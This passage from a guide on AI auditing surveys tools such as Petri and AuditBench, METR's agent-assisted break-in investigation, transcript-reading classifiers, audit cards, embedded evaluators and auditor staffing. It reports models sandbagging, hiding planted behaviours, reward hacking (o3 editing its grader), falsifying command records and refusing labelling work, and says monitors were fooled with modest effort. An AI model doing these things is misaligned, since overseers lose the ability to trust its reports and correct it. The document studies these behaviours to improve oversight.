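An evaluation harness finds only the errors that its questions expose, so its success rate depends on those questions. If they are badly chosen, it produces a precise score that measures the wrong thing.

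### Inventing the conversations

Petri, which Anthropic published in 2025, writes the test conversations itself:

1. The user writes a short instruction called a seed, such as "Find out whether the assistant will tell a landlord about a tenant's claim".
2. A language model, the auditor, turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the system prompt and the user's messages, and makes up the results of any tools.
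3. The model under test replies, and the auditor adapts its next message to the reply, often over many turns.
4. Another language model reads the transcript, scores it for several kinds of bad behaviour and writes a summary.

The user doesn't need to program much, but the results depend heavily on the seeds. A benefits officer may write better seeds than an engineer.

The user also has to read transcripts. In the game with three saboteurs, Treutlein and colleagues ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri with about 700 seeds per model. The summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged sabotage correctly, but two of the three saboteurs did not stand out in the overall report or the average scores. A few bad transcripts hardly change an average. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average rises by less than 0.1. The harmless models in the game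 also behaved erratically, which made the saboteurs harder to spot. All three would have stood out against the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team using such a tool should therefore sort the transcripts by score and read the highest-scoring ones first.

### Investigating a model with a planted flaw

An auditing agent decides for itself what to try next. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three early agents from Anthropic. The first investigates a model freely, the second builds tests for a particular behaviour, and the third looks for anything worrying. In one example, the first agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked whether it did.

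To measure how well such agents work, *AuditBench* uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to confess it. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It could write 25,000 tokens and then had ten guesses at the behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any guess correct.

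The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat window and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool has a helper model write many opening passages, which the model under test continues as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Success depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool exposed more than 80% of behaviours that a model had learned from documents describing them. It helped much less when a model had learned from example conversations, and that benefit largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing.

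The researchers also gave the agent summaries of conversations from the first version of Petri, and its success rate fell to 30.9%. The effect varied by behaviour. The agent recognised models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. The standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so they are much better suited to finding some flaws than others.

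Some tools turned up evidence of the flaw, but the agent still got the answer wrong because it used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to guess the flaw correctly from the evidence. A person might do better with the same evidence, but the experiment did not test people.

A success rate of 58% also doesn't measure false accusations, because every model in the benchmark had a flaw to find. Such accusations do occur. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded one version of an auditing model for alarming transcripts and another for correctly naming a planted behaviour. Both versions earned the reward without doing the job, by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions they had not established. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way its designers did not intend.

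Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including harmless models in the training. The final auditor, also based on Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. It rarely accused a harmless model, and it tended to run controlled experiments, varying one scenario at a time, instead of pressing the model to confess. Its realism score rose only from 4.6 to 14.0, which matters because a model that notices an artificial scenario may change its behaviour. A prospective buyer of an auditing tool should ask how often it accuses harmless models.

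### Reading 1,300 transcripts

METR relied on AI to read the evidence when it investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The three investigators, one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days on site to examine about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 2 million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them all.

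The researchers therefore handed most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for requests to a model and which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The work went roughly like this:

1. The researchers described a behaviour to look for, such as attempts to deceive people. They ended up with 12 of these searches.
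2. GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts in pieces, listed the most relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote a report.
4. The researchers looked at the reports and read selected passages themselves.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the 12 searches, the researchers had too little time to read or use much of the final results.

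Their most valuable check tested whether they had the right transcripts. On the second visit, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The researchers took 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the agent could trace only three of those. The team told OpenAI that it might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the collection held about 30% of the activity, and then shared 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. With these added, an agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and probably found the source of another six.

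The team also had to work out when things happened, because the transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run. It estimated the other times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test this method, the team hid each known time in turn and estimated it from the known times around it. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. This test was weighted towards stretches with many known times, so the team also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. All 20 estimates were within a few minutes.

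Neither check required anyone to read a whole transcript. Both compared the agents' work with something the researchers already knew or could find out independently. Other errors came to light more by luck or persistence:

- An agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.
- Another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.
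- The first search for deception missed cases in which agents had falsified the records of their own commands. A search written specifically for this found at least 96.
- A classifier could not reliably distinguish attempts to alter logs from attempts to trick the scoring system, so the team merged the two categories.
- An agent summarised an incident without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

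The falsified records affected about 7% of the transcripts. Those the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show that even a complete transcript may contain false entries.

METR regards the heavy use of "often-unreliable AI agents" as a serious limitation. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. A model from another developer could have read a sample of the same transcripts as a check, though it might have made many of the same mistakes.

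METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but it also says the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without the agents. Results that rest on an agent's summary are best treated as preliminary, and results the team checked against a known answer as much firmer.

### Repeating an investigation without people

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, called the work a "slop-vestigation". *How good are slop-vestigators* tests how much of an investigation AI agents can do alone. The test used 38 findings from a report that human researchers had published about another group of OpenAI agents, which had left messages on a German wiki. Twelve models were each given the wiki's logs and asked to write a report. Each report's score depended mostly on how many of the 38 findings it covered, and partly on how well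 its summary conveyed the story.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%, although some of its runs switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. More capable models did not always do better. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, partly because it was poor at choosing which findings to include in a short report.

The benchmark gives no credit for true findings that the human researchers missed, and it does not directly count false claims, so a score of about 50% doesn't mean that half of what the agents wrote was wrong. Another language model did the marking. Still, the result suggests that a team relying on one AI-written report would miss much of what careful people would find.

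The researchers also tested whether models were biased towards their own maker. OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to attribute the activity to an AI company. They were about as unlikely to do so when the researchers changed the logs to point to Anthropic, so there was no significant sign of loyalty to OpenAI. Whatever the cause, failing to reach that conclusion would be a problem for an investigator.

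### Testing the readers on labelled transcripts

Researchers need transcripts with known correct labels to measure how often an AI reader is right. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides 10,919 of them, from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed about a quarter of the transcripts, including all those labelled bad.

The collection includes 103 natural examples of reward hacking, here meaning that a model got around the rules of a task instead of doing it. It also includes examples of sandbagging. METR looked for natural cases and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning.

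*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the readers were set to flag 5% of harmless transcripts by mistake, the best ones caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every reader caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that marked its work so that the work would always pass.

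The figure for sandbagging is probably too optimistic for a model that is trying to hide its sandbagging. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious. In the sandbagging game, specialists at the AI Security Institute trained models to imitate weaker ones. The transcripts contained no obvious hints, and prompts designed to make the models admit to the imitation also failed.

The readers' success also depends on the material they have. In METR's original tests, access to the model's written reasoning helped a lot in detecting sandbagging but little in detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. A team looking for sandbagging should therefore ask for the reasoning as well as the outputs.

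Using the newest model as the reader may not work either. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, and Fable 5.1 refused the wiki investigation. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt might have gotten the models in their test to comply, but they kept METR's so the results would be comparable.

### One bad transcript in a thousand

As with the lie-detecting probes, most of a reader's alarms will be false if the base rate, the share of transcripts that are bad to begin with, is low. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and that the reader catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

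| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, or about one in 63, are correct. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 21 working weeks, and 20 bad transcripts would still go unchecked.

A second AI reader could reduce the number of alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 250 false alarms and 64 true ones, discarding 16 of the 80 bad transcripts the first reader caught. About one in five of the remaining alarms would be right. But two language models are likely to misread some of the same transcripts, so the real gain would be smaller.

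Judging the remaining alarms takes skill. When peralice skimmed runs in which a grader had flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, the alarms at first looked like grader errors. Reading more closely, peralice found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. A reviewer who only skimmed the runs would have recorded correct alarms as false.

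### Estimating how common a problem is

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. An estimate can allow for errors that would be fatal to a search for individual cases. If p is the true share of bad transcripts, s the share of them that the reader catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, the share it flags overall is:

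**q = p × s + (1 − p) × f**

Solving for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

**p = (q − f)/(s − f)**

In the example, q is 5.075%, so p is 0.075/75, or 0.1%, which is correct. The formula recovers how many transcripts are bad, even though the reader cannot identify which ones.

When the behaviour is rare, though, the team needs to know f very precisely to get an accurate estimate. Suppose the team believes f is 5%, but the reader flags 5.1% of harmless transcripts. The reader would flag 5,175 transcripts in total, and the formula would give 0.23%, more than twice the true share. If 10% of the transcripts were bad, the same mistake would change the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%.

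METR's collection contains 1,014 transcripts that people have confirmed as harmless. A false-alarm rate of 5% measured on these transcripts has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, which adds an uncertainty of about 1.8 points to the estimate of p. This is precise enough to distinguish a problem in 10% of transcripts from one in 2%, but not to measure a problem in one transcript out of a thousand. The error rates may also differ on other kinds of transcripts, such as conversations about housing benefit.

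Trends are easier to measure, because an AI judge's false alarms largely cancel out in the comparison if its error rates stay the same from month to month. Those rates may change if a new version of the agent writes in a different style. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges on 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents to look for exaggerated claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring, partly to see whether such behaviour becomes more or less common.

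The council could use an AI reader in both ways. At 200 questions a day, the chatbot answers about 6,000 a month. If 1% of the answers are seriously wrong and the reader has the error rates from the example, it will flag 48 of the 60 wrong answers and 297 correct ones. At two minutes each, a benefits officer could check those 345 answers in about 12 hours, compared with 200 hours for all 6,000. About one in seven of the flagged answers would need correcting, and the council could contact the residents who received them if it knew who they were.

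The council would first have to measure the error rates on its own answers. An officer could mark a few hundred, including some deliberately faulty ones, and see which the reader flags. The officer should also keep marking a random sample of unflagged answers, because any faults the reader misses will be among them.

### Templates and audit cards

Templates take over another part of a specialist's work, which is knowing what to ask and what to report. An audit card, which Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a short statement of the context that a reader needs to interpret an evaluation. It has six headings. Filled in for the investigation at OpenAI, it might look like this:

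| Heading | METR's investigation |
|---|---|
| Who assessed | Two METR staff and one Redwood Research staff member |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events from 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Method | AI agents searched the transcripts, and the researchers read selected passages |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers; no queries to the main model |
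| Integrity of the process | No fee, but free API credits from OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information |
| Review | OpenAI commented on several drafts |

METR includes all of this in its report, and adds that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions. Staufer and colleagues found that most evaluation reports leave out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the evaluators' access. A card makes such gaps easy to see, but it would not have revealed that an AI agent had left data out of a chart.

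There is little evidence that templates improve the assessment itself. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts helped design a template based on the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and American guidance on managing AI risks. The researchers used it to write a report on an app for improving meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then compared this report with one that followed the usual structure, and found that the new one was more complete and covered a broader range of effects.

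The comparison measured what readers thought of a finished report, but did not test whether teams with the template found more of a product's real faults. The people who designed the template also ran the study, and they note that template designers rarely publish any evaluation. Johnson and Heidari's earlier classroom experiment came closer to testing the assessment, since it found that templates led students to think of more harms, but it did not check whether the students' judgements were right.

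A better test would give two groups of teams the same chatbot with known faults, give only one group the template, and count how many faults each group finds and how many it reports wrongly. Without such evidence, the council can reasonably use a template as a reminder to ask about children, shared phones or conflicts of interest, but the template won't stop a team from entering the vendor's MMLU score under "accuracy".

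## Who should be on the team, and where they will come from

Somebody on the council's team has to know what MMLU measures to see that an MMLU score does not belong under "accuracy". None of the team's five members has test design in their job description. Other questions about the chatbot need other skills, and the council already employs people with some of them. Teams that assess the most advanced models are harder to staff, because too few people can do the work and the same organisations keep being asked.

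### The skills, and what goes unchecked without them

The table lists what a full assessment of the council's chatbot would draw on. The last column is a suggestion for this example.

| Skill | What goes unchecked without it | Where the council could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Whether an answer is right, and whether it leaves out a deadline | Its own benefits officers |
| Test design | Whether the questions resemble residents' own, and whether two officers would mark an answer the same way | A colleague who runs surveys, or a university |
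| Statistics | Whether chance could explain a gap between groups, or a clean result | An analyst from another department |
| Security | Whether a stranger can extract the system prompt, or plant instructions in a page that the chatbot reads | A testing firm, for a few days |
| Law | Which duties apply, and whether the contract gives the team the records it needs | Its own lawyer |
| Model training | Whether the vendor's fine-tuning changed answers on other subjects | The vendor's test results from before and after |
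| Interpretability | Whether the model hides something that its answers don't reveal | Nobody; the council depends on the developer and its outside auditors |

If no benefits officer checks the chatbot's answers, the council will soon find out, because a resident will come to the counter with a wrong one. A lack of statistical expertise is much harder to notice, because a report that mistakes a chance difference for discrimination reads just like a correct one. The council can do without interpretability expertise because its main worry is that the chatbot will be wrong, and a benefits officer can see that from the answers.

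An audit of a developer needs a different mix of people. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to check a company's controls and evidence. She thinks audits need both, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the second group, but the distinction is fair. Someone who can break a model's safeguards may not know how to check whether a company followed its own release procedure.

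### Whether an audit team must mirror the developer

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he thinks an audit team must include every role on the development team and can't audit any role it lacks.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) offers some evidence for his view. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Someone who had never worked with such software could have read its documentation for a month without discovering these weaknesses.

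An assessor can often judge a model's work by its results. A benefits officer can spot that a model has used last year's income limit without knowing how it was trained. A team made up only of developers would also lack skills that building models doesn't require. Apollo Research argues that investigating scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, takes different expertise from building models. The team may also need people for whom developers have no role, such as a resident who shares a phone with a violent partner.

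Chiodo's rule is more useful if a team applies it to its own conclusions instead of the developer's staff list. For each sentence in its report, someone on the team should be able to tell if it is false. To check "The chatbot made no serious errors on 300 residents' questions", the team needs a benefits officer and whoever drew the sample. It needs someone who has trained models and knows how rewards go wrong to check "Training did not reward the model for deceiving users", and without that person it can leave the sentence out.

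Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. The claim about documents exaggerates, since METR's investigators learned a great deal from OpenAI's transcripts, though being able to question OpenAI's researchers also helped. Staff can often tell auditors in a minute which records matter or what is missing from them.

### What the council could put together

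The council could do most of the work with people it already employs, none of whom needs to have trained a language model. One benefits officer can mark 300 answers in 25 hours, at five minutes each. A second officer can mark 60 of the same answers in five hours, and if the two often disagree, the marking guide needs revising before anyone relies on the results. An analyst who normally works on housing or public health figures could draw the sample and calculate the error rate in a few days.

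Security is the skill most worth paying for. Many public bodies already hire testers to attack their websites, and the council could add the chatbot to the next test. It should check that the testers have attacked language models before, because someone who only knows how to break into a server may not think of hiding an instruction in a guidance page.

The contract can secure much of the help that the council's own staff can't provide. Besides a fixed model version, the logs and the fine-tuning tests, it can require the vendor to name an engineer, rather than a salesperson, to answer the team's questions. The vendor's results aren't independent, so the team should ask for the transcripts behind them and mark 20 or 30 itself.

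If several councils buy the same product, they could share an evaluator. One team could test security, languages and behaviour after an update for all of them, while each council marked answers about its own rules. A small council that can't find an analyst or a partner can still make a more limited claim, such as "Two officers tried 40 questions and found one serious error", which is true and which the council could act on.

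### How few people there are

The supply of skilled people looks much worse for audits of the leading developers. Laws and policy proposals increasingly assign these audits to independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI companies much as accountants check a company's books. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) reports that too few people have the skills these organisations would need under the stricter proposals, and that training more may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of those skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one".

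METR, one of the best-known of these organisations, had about 35 staff in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in a Business Insider interview that it could raise the money to grow several times over but couldn't find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarises the interview in Chinese. Salaries in an earlier list of METR vacancies went up to $420,000.

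METR's progress report for its donors is more positive, describing strong interest from candidates between March and June and excellent hires from top PhD programmes. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation of 35 can fill a handful of posts with very good people and still have no way to find a hundred more. Both come from METR, which competes for these people and would gain if more entered the field, so they are weak evidence about the size of the shortage elsewhere.

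Government institutes pay much less. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised technical jobs that year at £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is well under half of METR's highest salary. The institute has still carried out some of the most demanding tests of 2026, so pay is evidently not all that attracts capable staff.

Developers and governments also rely on the same few people. Besides assessing companies, METR works with the UK institute, gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency NIST. Six of its staff now work inside Anthropic. If five developers each had a year-round team of six, they would need 30 people, nearly as many as METR employs, including non-technical staff such as recruiters and accountants.

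### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Those six are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to let such a team in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR "employee-like access".

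Anthropic has given the METR team equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but Amodei has said that it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

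OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training, tests or internal use lead models to subvert their own safeguards, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
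- Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to find out how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It also expects to test the monitors again.
- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

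Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do valuable research there, but it should not count as an independent check in the same sense as the other three.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms most fully. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw written reasoning and many old transcripts. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves each staff member, pays for computing but not for their work, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may not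 publish results about unreleased models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

Talking to staff is a particular problem. Apollo Research accepted a rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, that it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors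 may ask to speak to others, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Requiring approval in advance limits assessors, because the most useful conversation is often with someone they had not thought of. It also protects the company from offhand remarks that are wrong. A fairer rule might let assessors speak to anyone and give OpenAI a chance to correct factual errors before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI already asks for something similar. In principles it published in September, it asks assessors to let a company fix problems before they publish. That delay is sensible for a security hole, provided it has a limit.

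Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic made the redactions to keep confidential information from other developers, but it let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that evidence had been redacted. It listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

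An assessment like this isn't shallow, because the evidence may fully support the conclusion. But readers can't check whether it does, and a second expert would want to see any ambiguous evidence. The right to describe the gap is valuable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

### The case for embedding and the fear of capture

Anthropic argues that evaluators with deep access can examine information the company can't publish and report their conclusions on the public's behalf. It says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

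Apollo Research argues that specialists in detecting scheming, whose skills are scarce, can gather in one organisation and work with several developers, because detecting scheming does little to help a company sell its product. Apollo acknowledges that a developer will always know more about its own training runs than an outsider can learn, and says the arrangement only works if many developers let outsiders in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar division of labour, in which internal teams contribute knowledge of their systems and outsiders contribute independent methods and specialist expertise. All of these organisations do embedded evaluations, host them, or represent companies that do.

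The critics accept that embedded evaluators would learn more, but doubt that these evaluators would stay independent. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects companies to decide on redactions for political and commercial reasons.

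*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. He also objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because a bank can't remove its supervisor, while Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

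This last objection is hard to answer, because a promise that one side can withdraw gives the other a reason to be tactful. METR has admitted to having a similar worry when it wrote its report on OpenAI. The objection about friendship is harder to assess. METR did publish the finding that its researcher could fool Anthropic's monitors, and it told readers how much of its evidence Anthropic had redacted. Captured auditors would probably have said less about both. But outsiders can't know what softer findings METR left out, and the arrangement is only two months old.

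Other critics think evaluators are too worried about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. A small field whose members know one another and share many opinions will attract both complaints, whether or not a particular report is sound.

Some protections for the team's independence are easy to adopt. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and a cooling-off period, and Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. Developers could also rotate the evaluators who work inside the company and have a second team, which has never worked there, review the evidence before publication. The second team would need the unredacted report, so this would help only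 if companies trusted more outsiders. It would also require more evaluators, who are already scarce.

### Other ways to share scarce skill

Audits can share specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, so that an organisation strong in governance could bring in another for security or interpretability. An interpretability researcher could then serve several audits in a year. But one organisation has to answer for the whole conclusion, because if one group tests the model and another reviews the company's procedures, each may assume that the other has checked whether staff followed those procedures when they released the model.

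Accreditation would help buyers identify qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of certificate with endorsements for particular specialities, which suits the work better than a single licence because very few people could pass an examination in all of it. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. But accreditation wouldn't make anyone an expert, and a scheme strict enough to exclude weak auditors would at first reduce the number available.

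Somebody also has to inspect the auditors' work. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an American group that campaigns for AI legislation, points to reputation as a safeguard. It cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen's excellent reputation did not stop it from approving those accounts, so the example arguably supports a stronger remedy. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. New York's experience with hiring software suggests that such a body would need its own technical staff.

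Government testing teams avoid the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. They can handle classified subjects such as weapons, and a company can't as easily switch to another tester. According to Irwin, most people working on verification organisations in the United States think the government is too slow, too political or too short of money. The UK institute is a partial counterexample, since it tests leading models before release and publishes unflattering results. But it does so by agreement with the companies, and it has to recruit from the same pool.

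### What the law asks of assessors

Most of the new American rules require an outside assessor and leave open what that person must know.

| Rule | Status | What it means for assessors |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | A state agency will bring together working groups to set standards for verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody may offer or carry out an AI audit without joining a state register |
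| Illinois SB 315 | Passed July 2026 and signed | Leading developers need an independent audit every year |
| Massachusetts, Mass Wins Act | Still in conference between the two chambers on 13 November 2026 | Would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Companies bring in outside auditors or evaluators, with no definition of who qualifies |
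| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties start from December 2027 | Outside certifiers need permanent staff with experience of the relevant kind of AI |

Johnson (2026) writes in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators and whether it should define an adequate audit. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, so its legislators could have a bill in early 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, has a section on audits, but Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass this Congress.

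The Illinois audit checks whether companies keep their own promises. This is a light requirement, as Irwin notes, though stronger than anything before it. A developer that promises less will find it easier to pass.

Europe's rules go furthest in requiring competence. Besides the requirement for certifiers, the AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate general-purpose models, and they must have relevant expertise and no ties to a provider. The voluntary Code of Practice asks developers of the most capable models to use outside evaluators who know the particular risk and have experience testing models. The code lets a developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified go ahead without them, as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account.

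### When demand outruns supply

The Accord will be the first real test of the market for auditors. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators on their premises, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had four weeks to find auditors.

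Desai warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. This is likely when the commitment sets a deadline but doesn't define the assessment. A company can always find a firm to confirm that a policy exists, that a committee met and that someone signed the form, but it may not find one that can tell whether the model deceives its testers. If either report satisfies the commitment, the one on procedures will usually be cheaper and faster, and less likely to contain bad news.

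Checklists are useful for finding out whether a company follows its own release procedure, and a company that doesn't has a serious problem whatever its model is like. Large accounting and security firms could supply many people who know how to inspect records for this. The danger is that readers may take the resulting report as evidence about the model's behaviour. Retesting on a schedule can help. Desai describes a new American offering that combines a standard review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

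Legislators could also let demand for evaluators grow more slowly. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and a colleague are drafting a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until enough independent organisations exist. The European exception instead allows a company to go without an evaluation rather than use an unqualified evaluator. This is more honest than a checklist, but it gives the company little reason to look hard for an evaluator.

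In 2027, the leading developers will very probably need more people who can judge a model's behaviour from the inside than are available. The Massachusetts proposal alone would require three catastrophic-risk evaluations a year from each company it covers. The council doesn't compete for those people, but vendors will soon attach the evaluators' reports to tenders. Before the council relies on a report, its procurement officer can ask the vendor who did the work, what experience they had, which safeguards they examined and what they left out.
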